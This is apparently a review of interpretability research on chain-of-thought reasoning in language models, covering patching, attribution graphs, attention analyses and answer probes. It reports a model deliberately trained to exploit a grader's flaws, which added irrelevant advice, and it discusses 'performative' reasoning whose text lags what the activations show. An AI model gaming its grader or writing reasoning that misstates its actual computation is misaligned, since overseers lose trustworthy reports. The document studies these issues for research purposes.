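Dura and colleagues also tested whether the model needs the selected heads, by setting their outputs to zero while the model wrote its reasoning. The unaltered model solved 21 of the 32 problems. It solved none with the JSD-selected heads switched off, and 12 with the same number of randomly chosen heads switched off. But switching off the heads that responded most to random vectors left only 4 correct, so a large part of the damage may come from disabling heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. The model also failed in several ways, sometimes losing the phrase "The answer is", mixing up the example with the question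 or garbling a number. Dura and colleagues therefore describe the heads as supporting reasoning alongside other functions, and do not claim a circuit for reasoning alone.

The study shows that patching activations from a written solution into a run without one can shift the answer, provided that several heads are patched together. The result is less informative about reasoning models. Qwen2.5-0.5B reasons here because its prompt contains an example, and Dura and colleagues' definition of chain of thought excludes models trained to reason. A prompted solution to a short word problem has little room for the backtracking and abandoned attempts that make long traces hard to align. The scores also cover only the first token of the answer, which for 47 is the 4, because Qwen's tokenizer splits numbers into digits.

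### Sparse features at the end of the prompt

Another way to avoid matching positions is to patch only the last token of the prompt, which exists in every run. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein did this with SAE features in two older open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B. They used GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. One version of each prompt began with three worked examples, and the other contained only the problem.

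They trained SAEs on the layer 2 activations for each kind of prompt. They then used the SAEs to write the last token's activation as a list of features and replaced some of the plain prompt's values with values from the prompt with examples. Finally, they converted the list back into an activation, ran the remaining layers and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. In Pythia-2.8B, the patch consistently raised the log-probability, and in one setting patching only two features raised it by more than 3.2. In Pythia-70M, the patch did not reliably raise it and often lowered it.

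Chen and colleagues conclude that a chain-of-thought prompt makes the internal computation more faithful to the written reasoning, but only in a large enough model. Their experiment cannot show this, because it patches activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning steps to test. The two prompts also differ in more than reasoning, because the plain prompt has no examples. A feature that responds to a series of solved mathematics problems could make a correct answer more likely without encoding any part of the solution.

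Another problem is that base models this small solve very few GSM8K problems, with or without examples. A gain of 3.2 in log-probability multiplies a probability by about 25, but that could mean raising the probability of the correct answer from one in a million to one in 40,000. A model that still gets the problem wrong has no successful reasoning to explain. Results from only two models, one forty times the size of the other, are also weak evidence for a threshold. Experiments on Pythia-2.8B can show that the patching method runs, but testing the claim about faithful reasoning would require a model that solves the problems by writing out steps.

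One finding does agree with the Qwen study. In Pythia-2.8B, randomly chosen features often worked better than the features that differed most between the two prompts. In Chen and colleagues' example, the score rose from 1.2 to 4.3. They infer that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. The size of a difference may also be a poor guide to what later layers use. Either way, ranking features by how much they changed did not locate the important ones.

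Chen and colleagues also scored how well a language model's description of each feature predicted when that feature was active. In Pythia-2.8B, the average score was 0.056 with examples and −0.013 without. The difference is statistically significant, but both averages are so close to zero that the descriptions predicted very little. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their patching does not trace effects through the reasoning process, which they attribute to SAEs working on snapshots of single activations.

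### The cost of a full scan and the gradient shortcut

Even if positions matched, patching a whole trace would take a long time. On one graphics card, Dura and colleagues needed 29.58 seconds to patch all 336 heads for one token position. For a trace of 4,208 tokens, the average in the experiments by Bogdan and colleagues, that comes to

$$4{,}208 \times 29.58 \text{ s} \approx 124{,}500 \text{ s} \approx 35 \text{ hours}$$

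That time covers one trace, one destination and a model with half a billion parameters. The 14-billion-parameter model that Bogdan and colleagues studied has 1,920 heads, so the scan would take more than eight days even if each run took no longer than on the smaller model. A study that also varied the destination would have to cover about 17.7 million pairs of positions.

Attribution patching is the usual way to save time, because one backward pass through the network gives the gradient of the score for every component at once. If $a$ is the activation, $\delta$ the change that a patch would make and $S$ the score, then

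$$\text{true effect} = S(a + \delta) - S(a), \qquad \text{estimate} = \nabla S \cdot \delta$$

The estimate assumes that the score keeps changing at its initial rate all the way from $a$ to $a + \delta$. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, work out what this leaves out:

$$\text{error} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the score, or how its gradient changes as the activation moves. Suppose the gradient predicts an effect of 2 and $\delta^{\top} H \delta$ is −3. The corrected estimate is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, a quarter of the gradient-only estimate.

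Earlier repairs measured this curvature at the patched component, but Zhang and Wang found that most of it comes from the network downstream of the patch. Across three model families, the full curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the local value gave errors of more than 750 per cent, worse than no correction. Zhang and Wang instead compute the network's curvature only in the direction of the patch, which takes about three times as much computation as one backward pass. They also propose a warning score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the estimate. In the example above it is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, which would be a reason to apply the correction or run the real patch.

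For large changes, splitting the patch into five smaller steps and correcting each one reduced the error by up to 82 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. This improvement holds for the kind of comparison that attribution patching was designed for, two matched inputs that differ in a name or a few tokens.

When two traces do not match, the change $\delta$ is undefined, because it is the difference between activations at corresponding positions. If a researcher pairs positions anyway, their activations may be far apart, and the error left after the correction can grow with the cube of that distance, so doubling $\delta$ can make this error eight times as large. The method also treats the text as fixed, so it estimates the direct effect at best, because gradients do not pass through a sampled token, as the previous section explained.

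The warning score divides by the estimated effect of a component, so it becomes very large or undefined when that effect is near zero. Dura and colleagues found such near-zero effects for single heads in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where effects appeared only when several heads changed together. Zhang and Wang correct each component separately, but joint patches add terms for every pair of components. They note that the number of calculations needed to measure all these terms grows with the square of the number of components.

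### When the intervention changes the mechanism

A researcher can make positions match by writing the traces to a template. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, did this at Brown University with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that is trained to reason. The task was to add two three-digit numbers. The model's own traces varied in punctuation and in the order of the digits, so they wrote 256 traces in one fixed format based on what it usually produced. Only the numbers differ, and every position has the same role in all 256. For 111 + 435, the main part reads:

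"111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546. So the sum is 546."

They changed one number and checked the model's next result. If the second "511" becomes "611", a model that uses this number should write 641 next. If it still writes 541, the result must have come from somewhere else. The model followed the altered number 39.3 per cent of the time on average over five steps of the trace. For the step from 511 to 541, the rate was only 21.1 per cent, which by the usual logic of patching means that the model barely uses this number.

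But the number appears twice, once as a result and once at the start of the next sum. Kang and colleagues also changed the other copy, both copies at once, and the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws from every earlier one. The table shows the share of cases in which the model wrote the sum that fits the altered number.

| Intervention | Model follows the altered number |
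|---|---|
| Change the first "511" | 9.4% |
| Change the second "511" | 21.1% |
| Change both | 100% |
| Change the second, with attention patterns from traces without errors | 73.3% |
| Change the second, with attention patterns from traces with errors | 14.7% |

The same number in the same step thus appears almost irrelevant or completely decisive, depending on the experiment. The final answer behaves similarly, since the trace states the sum twice before the model gives it to the user. The model always gave the original answer when only the later copy was changed, but gave the altered answer 99.2 per cent of the time when both were.

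Kang and colleagues argue that the intervention changes the mechanism it is supposed to measure. In an unaltered trace, the model may simply use the 511. Once the two copies differ, it relies less on them and often recovers the right sum from the two numbers in the question. The attention results support this account. When the researchers forced the model to attend as it does in traces without errors, it mostly followed the altered number. Attention patterns from other traces with errors did not have this effect, so merely replacing the patterns does not explain the difference.

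They also left the token unchanged and replaced the activation at its position, one layer at a time. The model mostly followed the altered number when the replacement was in layers 5 to 19, and mostly gave the original result when it was earlier or later. Late replacements probably fail because the information has already moved to later positions. The failure of early replacements fits the idea that the model checks a number in its first few layers and discounts it if it conflicts with the rest of the text. A replacement made after this check would not be discounted.

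Kang and colleagues let the model continue freely from the altered traces and labelled 60 of the continuations by hand. In 73.3 per cent, the model pointed out the error and corrected it. In 13.3 per cent, it carried on with the error but still gave the right answer. In another 10 per cent, it added a step that cancelled the error. For example, one altered trace for 252 + 175 continued "252 + 500 − 325", which gives the correct answer, 427. Only 3.3 per cent of the continuations followed the error to a wrong answer, though this share was 11.7 per cent when a language model labelled all 3,072 continuations. A researcher who scored only the final answer would find almost no effect, even though the altered number changed what the model wrote next in most of the traces.

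These results resemble the behavior of the backup components described earlier, which take over when a researcher disables the main one. Kang and colleagues point out two differences: a small error in the text is enough to cause the switch, without any damage to the network, and the switch affects whether the written steps describe how the model reached its answer.

The same measurements could also reflect a single mechanism that weighs several sources and gives a number more weight when its copies agree. An edit would then give that mechanism unusual input without replacing it. Some of the evidence fits this explanation, since Kang and colleagues found that the model often gave substantial probability to both the original and the altered result in the same run. Under either explanation, a model that ignores a contradictory number may still have used that number when nothing contradicted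 it.

The 73.3 per cent figure is no better as a measure of normal behaviour, because forcing attention patterns from one problem onto another that contains an error also puts the model in a state it would not reach by itself. The result shows that attention is involved in discounting the number, but does not measure how much the model relies on attention in ordinary use.

The task also makes this kind of recovery easier. GPT-OSS-20B may add three-digit numbers without written steps, which would give it another way to reach the answer when the text is wrong. Most of the other steps that Kang and colleagues tested showed the pattern less clearly. On a problem that the model can solve only through its text, an altered step might change the answer more often. Kang and colleagues suspect the side effect would persist, because each step of a hard problem is still easy.

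Edits like these also leave the model with off-policy text, meaning text it would have been unlikely to write at that point. Changing both copies of the number removed the contradiction between them, and this took only two edits because the template fixed where the copies were. In a trace of several thousand tokens, a result can recur many times, sometimes in words or inside a larger expression. A researcher who misses one copy may get a figure like the 9.4 per cent in the table instead of the 100 per cent.

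## Circuit analysis over thousands of tokens

Activation patching needs two runs with matching positions, which long traces rarely have. An attribution graph needs only one run. It traces a single output token back through internal features to the input tokens, and a researcher can build one for any token in a finished trace. But it is hard to get from explanations of single tokens to an explanation of the reasoning.

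### How an attribution graph explains one token

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a graph for that token. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to raise the logit of "Austin". Another path goes directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

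To build such graphs, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network made of sparse features. Unlike an SAE, which reconstructs an activation, a transcoder approximates what the MLPs compute from it. Each feature takes the activation at one layer as input and adds to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. With the largest transcoder in place of its MLPs, a small 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original model on half of the test prompts. The test excluded easy prompts, on which the original model was more than 80 per cent confident.

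Agreement on half the prompts is too little to explain a particular output, so they correct the substitute for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add an error term equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong. They also fix the attention patterns, or attention weights, at their values in the real run, and do the same for the factors that rescale activations. The corrected substitute then matches the real model's output exactly, and the input to each feature becomes a sum:

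$$h_t = \sum_s a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $h_t$ is the input to feature $t$, $a_s$ is the activity of an earlier feature $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection between them. Input tokens and error terms contribute in the same way. Suppose a Texas feature receives 6 units from Dallas features, 1 from the word "state" and 1 from an error term. In the graph, Dallas features then account for three quarters of its input.

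Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so software removes the least influential ones. The default settings remove about nine tenths of the nodes, while the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by 20 per cent. Researchers then group related features by hand and name the groups.

The corrected substitute may still reach the right output by a different route from the real model, so a graph is only a hypothesis. Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by switching off features in the real model. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, but predictions were much worse for effects many layers later. Lindsey and colleagues report that graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. The examples are short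 and don't involve the model writing long traces. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for building such graphs on open models, and said the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps.

### What the graph takes as given

Suppose a researcher builds a graph for "408" in the trace "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so the total is 408." The graph might show features for 340 and 68 feeding into features for a sum near 400 that ends in 8. It can include computation at earlier positions, but it doesn't trace how the model produced the earlier tokens in the trace. It treats "340," which the model wrote, as an input like the words of the question. The graph therefore can't explain why the model split the problem into 17 × 20 and 17 × 4 when it could have started with 17 × 25.

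The probability of a whole trace is a product with one factor for each token $x_t$:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_T \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid \text{prompt}, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

One graph explains the logit behind one of these factors. A trace of 4,208 tokens has 4,208 factors. A researcher could in principle build a graph for each and join them, since the token "20" is the output of one graph and an input to all later ones. The joined graph would still not account for the random sampling of each token. If "20" had a probability of 0.6 and "25" a probability of 0.4, the graph can explain the 0.6, but not why "20" was sampled instead of "25". The later graphs also can't show what would have followed "25", because their error terms and attention weights were computed on the text that contains "20".

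The size of the graphs is also a problem. Ameisen and colleagues find around a hundred active features at each token position, so the graph for the last token of a 4,208-token trace starts with about 420,000 features. Removing nine tenths would leave 42,000. Most positions may have little effect on any one token, so pruning could remove far more. But even pruned graphs for short prompts contain hundreds of nodes and take a long time to read.

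Lindsey and colleagues show how a graph for one token can help explain a longer text. They studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in an automatic grader. After listing law schools, this model tended to add irrelevant advice. In 50 sampled continuations, 42 per cent told the reader to call 9-1-1 on witnessing a crime and 56 per cent told them to vote. A graph for the first word of the advice linked it to features related to the grader's flaws. When the researchers suppressed these features, the shares in 50 new continuations fell to 6 per cent and zero, respectively. They used the graph to choose which features to change, then sampled continuations to measure the effect on the text. This was easier because they knew at which word the unwanted behaviour began, which is often unclear in a long mathematical trace.

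The position of a feature can matter as much as the feature itself. In another example, the model wrote a line of verse to rhyme with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the preceding line break, and suppressing "rabbit" there made the model write a different line ending in "habit". Steering the same features at other tokens had no effect on the last word. A description of this circuit therefore has to include the line break as well as the features. Lindsey and colleagues often find important information on line breaks, full stops and other punctuation. A position described as "the full stop after the plan" may therefore be easier to find in a second trace than "token 1,912", but only if that trace also contains a plan.

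### Why attention selects one earlier token

Fixing the attention weights removes part of the explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that the model copied the earlier "Sally", but not why attention selected that word over the others. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this omission left their graphs "essentially useless".

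This omission probably matters often in a reasoning trace, where the model must repeatedly look up results it wrote hundreds of tokens earlier. In the addition experiment by Kang and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B followed an altered number far more often when given attention patterns from error-free traces than when using its own. An attribution graph would take either set of patterns as given, so it couldn't explain the difference.

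Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover part of this gap. An attention head first computes a score for each earlier position from two activations: $q$ at the position that is reading and $k$ at the position it might read from. If SAEs rewrite both as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

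$$\text{score} = q^{\top} W k \approx \sum_{i,j} f_i \, g_j \left(d_i^{\top} W d_j\right)$$

The matrix $W$ belongs to the head, $f_i$ is the strength of feature $d_i$ in $q$, and $g_j$ is the strength of feature $d_j$ in $k$. The approximation omits bias and error terms. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to a connection in the graph, so a researcher can see which scores to examine.

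In the Aunt Sally example, the relevant heads seemed to combine a search for any name with a search for the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" from the calculation of the heads' attention scores, the model gave generic aunt names instead of "Sally". They had to intervene on 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, probably because other heads compensate when only a few change.

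A head turns its scores $s_j$ into weights that add up to 1:

$$\text{weight}_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Each position competes with all the others for attention. If the other scores are equal, a token among ten needs a score about 2.2 higher than the rest to receive half of the attention, since ln 9 ≈ 2.2. Among 4,208 tokens, it needs a lead of about 8.3. Explaining why one position received the most attention also means explaining why the other 4,207 scored lower. Kamath and colleagues say that their method can show what lowered each of these scores, but that a person still has to search for the ones that matter.

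The extension also makes the graph less reliable in how it represents influence through the MLPs. Kamath and colleagues use SAEs instead of transcoders, so they estimate this influence from gradients, and they warn that the results may hold only for one specific prompt. Zhang and Wang cite evidence from Méloux and colleagues that attribution patching, another gradient method, is unstable when the prompt changes. Each time a trace is resampled, later tokens depend on different text, so a circuit found in one trace needs testing on others before it can count as a general explanation.

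### Tracing an answer back to the question

Some attribution methods ignore internal features and score each input token by its contribution to an output. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) argues that the current approach fails on generated text because it measures only the direct influence of the prompt on each new token. It proposes also tracing influence through the tokens the model wrote in between.

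Suppose a method attributes 5 per cent of "408" directly to the question, 50 per cent to "340" and 45 per cent to "68". The question's full share also includes its influence through those two partial products. If both came entirely from the question, its full share is 5 + 50 + 45 = 100 per cent. If the model had instead produced the 68 from a learned pattern unrelated to the question, the share would be 55 per cent.

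*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* describes how, on long traces, existing tools tend to credit the model's intermediate text instead of the original input. These tools also become extremely slow, since scoring a 100-token answer one token at a time against a 4,208-token trace produces about 420,000 scores. The paper's method, FlashTrace, scores the whole answer at once.

Nguyen (2026) argues that it is often unclear what an attribution method should count as an input, because generated tokens are first outputs and then inputs to later steps. Nguyen proposes that researchers specify what each attribution claim covers. To explain why "408" followed the existing text, they need to count the earlier generated token "340" as an input. To find which part of the problem mattered, they need to trace back through "340" to the problem itself. In either case, the attribution shares describe the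 trace the model wrote and don't show what it would have written if "340" had been missing.

### Sentences as the unit of analysis

Bogdan and colleagues worked with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 introduced earlier, which has 48 layers with 40 attention heads each. In an average trace of 4,208 tokens, every token attends to itself and to all earlier tokens, so the number of attention weights is

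$$\frac{4{,}208 \times 4{,}209}{2} \times 1{,}920 \approx 17 \text{ billion}$$

At ten weights a second, reading them would take more than 50 years. Breaking the underlying scores into pairs of features, as Kamath and colleagues do, would multiply the number by about 10,000 if a hundred features are active at each position. The same trace has 144 sentences, which form only

$$\frac{144 \times 143}{2} = 10{,}296$$

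pairs of an earlier and a later sentence. Keeping the 1,920 heads separate gives about 20 million values, which is still a lot, but a computer can summarise them by head or by sentence.

Sentences are also easier to compare across traces than individual tokens. Two traces may both contain a sentence that proposes checking the result, even if the wording and length differ. Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o sort sentences into eight types, such as planning, recalling a fact, calculating, expressing uncertainty and checking. A linear probe on last-layer activations, averaged over each sentence, recovered these types with an F1 score of 0.71, where 1 is perfect. The activations therefore contain information about sentence type, though some of it may just reflect wording, since "Wait" is a strong clue that the model is reconsidering.

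Hu and colleagues describe other studies that use a language model to arrange whole steps into trees or build graphs by clustering similar steps. Graphs of reasoning models' traces contain more cycles than graphs of base models' traces, and such structural properties correlate with performance. These graphs can show that a trace returns to an earlier idea, but because they are built from the written steps, they don't show whether the model's computation used that idea.

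Averaging attention weights over sentences can hide attention to a single important token. A sentence in these traces has about 29 tokens, so two sentences form about 850 token pairs. If a head attends from one token in the later sentence to one number in the earlier sentence with a weight of 0.9, and every other weight between the two sentences is zero, the average is about 0.001. A head with a weight of 0.002 between every pair of tokens would look twice as important, even though it retrieves nothing in particular.

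Sentence boundaries cause another problem. In the template that Kang and colleagues used, the three additions from 111 + 400 to 546 form one sentence, which contains both copies of 511. The effect of having two copies would then lie inside a single node of a sentence graph. A boundary can also separate a calculation from its result. If the researcher averages over heads as well, the graph no longer shows which parts of the network performed the computation. It may show that one sentence depends on another, but this is a weaker claim than one about a circuit.

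### Receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues looked for heads that concentrate attention on a few sentences. For each head, they averaged the attention weights between every pair of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from later sentences at least four places away. This gives one value per sentence. They measured how uneven these values $x$ are by their kurtosis:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(x - \mu)^4\right]}{\sigma^4}$$

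Here $\mu$ is the average and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. The fourth power makes rare, extreme values count heavily. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. For a head attending to 100 sentences, the kurtosis is 98 if all its attention goes to one sentence and 1 if it attends equally to 50 and ignores the rest. Bogdan and colleagues call the heads with high kurtosis receiver heads. Kurtosis measures only the shape of the distribution, so a head that sends very little attention to distant sentences can still score high if most of that attention goes to one of them.

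Across heads, kurtosis on half of the problems had a correlation of 0.67 with kurtosis on the other half. The standard correction for using only half the data puts the reliability for all ten problems at about 0.80, so a head's tendency to concentrate attention is fairly stable, at least on difficult mathematics. Part of this stability may reflect depth, since receiver heads are more common in the later layers of this model.

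The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads. But randomly chosen heads reached 0.45, so much of the agreement isn't specific to receiver heads. The receiver heads attended most to sentences containing plans, expressions of uncertainty or checks of earlier work, and very little to calculations. The pattern was similar in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, another distilled reasoning model.

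Evidence that reasoning training strengthens these heads is mixed. Bogdan and colleagues ran the same traces through the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and its base version, and the sentences that receiver heads favoured most got 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning model. They found no such difference for the Llama model and call the conclusion "somewhat tenuous".

They also tested whether the model needs these heads by switching off different numbers of them while it solved 32 problems. For comparison, they switched off the same number of other heads in the same layers.

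| Heads switched off | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

The intact model solved 64.1 per cent of the problems. Switching off 128 heads made no significant difference, whichever heads Bogdan and colleagues chose. When they switched off 512, accuracy was 9.6 percentage points lower without the receiver heads than without other heads. That gap is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but 512 is more than a quarter of the network's heads, and removing the other heads also did severe damage. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that long traces give the model many chances to correct errors and compensate for missing heads. The experiment is evidence that receiver heads as a group matter somewhat more than others, but it doesn't show what any single one contributes.

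### Attention suppression

A sentence can receive a lot of attention without changing what follows. Bogdan and colleagues therefore also blocked all later tokens from attending to one sentence at a time, in every layer and head, and left the text unchanged. They measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions for each later token with and without the block.

Suppose the model normally gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the block changes this to 0.6 and 0.4. The KL divergence is

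$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.23$$

If the probabilities moved only to 0.89 and 0.11, the KL divergence would be about 0.0005. For each later sentence, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the logarithms of its tokens' KL divergences. Taking logarithms prevents one strongly affected token from dominating the average, but it also makes a rise from 0.0005 to 0.005 count as much as a rise from 0.05 to 0.5.

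The method is meant to isolate direct effects between sentences. The text is fixed, so blocking one sentence cannot change the words of later ones. But the measured effect of sentence 10 on sentence 30 may still pass through sentence 20, because blocking sentence 10 changes the activations at sentence 20, which can in turn affect those at sentence 30.

As with patching, keeping the text fixed can also hide a dependence. If sentence 11 repeats a result from sentence 10, the model can get that result from sentence 11 when processing later sentences, so blocking sentence 10 may have little effect on them.

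### How far the two methods agree with resampling

Bogdan and colleagues compared both methods with resampling, which measures what changes when the model rewrites the trace from a chosen sentence onward. They used Spearman correlations ($\rho$), where 1 means two methods rank everything in the same order and 0 means the rankings have no consistent relationship. The last column shows how often two methods would agree on which of two items scores higher, compared with 50 per cent by chance. These figures are calculated from the correlations by assuming that the scores are roughly bell-shaped.

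| Compared with resampling | Average ρ | 95% interval | Agreement on two items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from receiver heads | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 | 57% |
| Attention suppression, all sentence pairs | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 | 57% |
| Attention suppression, fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 | 62% |

The first correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 traces and the second in 19, which is too consistent to be chance. But 57 per cent agreement is far too low to trust any particular link between two sentences.

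Bogdan and colleagues consider the suppression correlations substantial, because the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. Both points are fair. If noise accounted for three quarters of the variation in the resampling scores and the suppression scores were noise-free, a true correlation of 0.40 would be measured as 0.20. But both methods are likely to find stronger links between nearby sentences, which could produce a positive correlation even if the methods disagreed about which sentences matter. Comparing only pairs of sentences the same distance apart would show how much agreement remains.

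Receiver-head attention and resampling aren't interchangeable measures of a sentence's importance. Sentences that check earlier work, for example, receive a lot of attention from receiver heads but score relatively low when resampling measures their effect on the final answer. The model may attend to a check without changing its answer, especially if the check confirms that answer. Attention scores take little compute and can help researchers find sentences worth testing, but they don't replace resampling.

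A sentence's place in the trace also affects its receiver-head score. Attention weights add up to 1, so later in the trace they are spread over more earlier sentences. Bogdan and colleagues give the example of two important sentences receiving 50 per cent of the attention each early on, and ten receiving 10 per cent each later. Distance has the opposite effect, because a late sentence is closer, on average, to the sentences that follow it, and tokens attend more to recent text. Leaving out the nearest sentences only partly corrects for this, and the two effects may not cancel out. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign in exploratory checks that position invalidated their findings, but it could still distort comparisons between types of sentence. For example, sentences that check earlier work mostly appear in the second half of a trace.

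Attention suppression also puts the model in a state that never arises in normal use, because the later text may refer to a result that the model can no longer access. A large KL divergence could then reflect this mismatch as well as the loss of information. Bogdan and colleagues used this method in a case study of a base-16 conversion and traced a plausible chain of proposal, discrepancy and correction, which they call a "tentative CoT circuit" (CoT stands for chain of thought). They acknowledge that their analyses don't fully handle sentences with several sufficient causes, the same problem that redundant components pose for activation patching.

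## Probing for the answer partway through a trace

Attention suppression shows which earlier sentences a model's predictions depend on, but not what the model has computed by a given point. Researchers can study this by training a probe on activations from the middle of a trace, most commonly to predict the model's final answer. If a probe can predict that answer after 50 tokens of a 4,000-token trace, much of the remaining text may contribute little to reaching it.

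### Choosing a label and a token

For the Eiffel Tower probe, the label was a fact about the landmark and the token was the last one in its name. A trace has no equally obvious label or token. Suppose a reasoning model gets a multiple-choice question, writes 1,000 tokens and answers C. To train a probe at token 300, the researcher needs a label for that position, but the model has not answered yet and may not have settled on an option.

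The usual solution is to let the model finish and then label every earlier position with its final answer, right or wrong. If the trace ends with C, token 300 is labelled C even if the model favoured B at that point. The probe learns to predict the final answer. When a well-calibrated probe gives an answer 70 per cent confidence, the model ends with that answer 70 per cent of the time.

The probe also has to work on text of any length. If it were trained only on complete traces, it could rely on the last few sentences, where the answer usually appears. Researchers therefore cut each trace at random points and train the probe on the text before the cut. In the example, the first 130 tokens and the first 640 tokens could both be training examples with the label C.

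A linear probe at token 300 may be reading a comma in a sentence about something else. An attention probe can instead draw on all the activations so far, $h_1$ to $h_t$. In its basic form,

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_i}}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{q \cdot h_j}}, \qquad p(\text{answer}) = \text{softmax}\Big(W \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_i h_i + b\Big)$$

Training sets the vector $q$, which picks out useful tokens, and $W$ and $b$, which turn the pooled activation into a probability for each option. As in an attention head, a token that scores far above the rest gets most of the weight, so the probe can use a sentence that determined the answer 500 tokens earlier.

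### Reasoning Theater

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) trained both kinds of probe on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B, using two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux has 5,280 questions from 57 subjects, and many of the questions need little more than recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

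On DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, the best attention probe predicted the final answer with 88.0 per cent accuracy, averaged over all positions in a trace. The best linear probe reached 31.9 per cent, close to the chance level of about 28 per cent. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the model does not keep its likely answer in readable form at every token. On GPQA-Diamond, attention probes trained only on MMLU reached 67.8 per cent accuracy for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.7 per cent for GPT-OSS.

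They compared the probes with two other ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished trace. In forced answering, they cut the trace, added text that ends the reasoning and begins an answer, and read the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D. In text monitoring, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the unfinished trace and named the option the reasoning model seemed to be heading for, or "N/A" if the text did not yet show one.

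On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the trace, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved over the trace. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model goes on writing as if it were still working out an answer that its activations already reveal. To measure this, they divided the traces into bins of 5 per cent of their length, fitted smooth curves to the accuracies and compared the slopes:

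$$\text{performativity rate} = \text{average of } \left|\Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{monitor}}\right|$$

Here $\Delta$ is the slope of an accuracy curve. They also calculated the rate with forced answering in place of the probe.

| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
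| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

If position in the trace runs from 0 to 1, the average slope of a curve equals its total rise, so a rate of 0.417 means roughly that the monitor's accuracy rose by 42 percentage points more than the probe's, because the probe had less left to gain. A rate near zero means the two improved together. But a probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout would also give a rate of zero, even though the text would leave out just as much at the end as at the beginning. The contrast between easy and hard questions is much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose rate on GPQA-Diamond is about half its rate on MMLU.

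Part of the monitor's early disadvantage may also come from its instructions. Boppana and colleagues told it not to solve the question itself and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, whereas the probe and forced answering always favour some option. The instructions do suit a test of what the trace openly reveals.

Probes at the start of the trace predicted the answer less accurately for smaller models. On MMLU, the best probe's average accuracy rose from 55 per cent for a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 to 73 per cent for the 32-billion version. This fits the idea that a model has more left to compute when the questions are hard for it.

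### Backtracking and early stopping

If a model has already settled on its answer, a sentence such as "Wait, let me reconsider" could be for show. Boppana and colleagues had a language model mark the steps (here, paragraphs) in which the reasoning model backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered something. They then compared the traces in which the probe was at least 90 per cent confident throughout with the other traces. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, 215 of 522 traces met this threshold, and they contained 0.020 marked steps per step of reasoning, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

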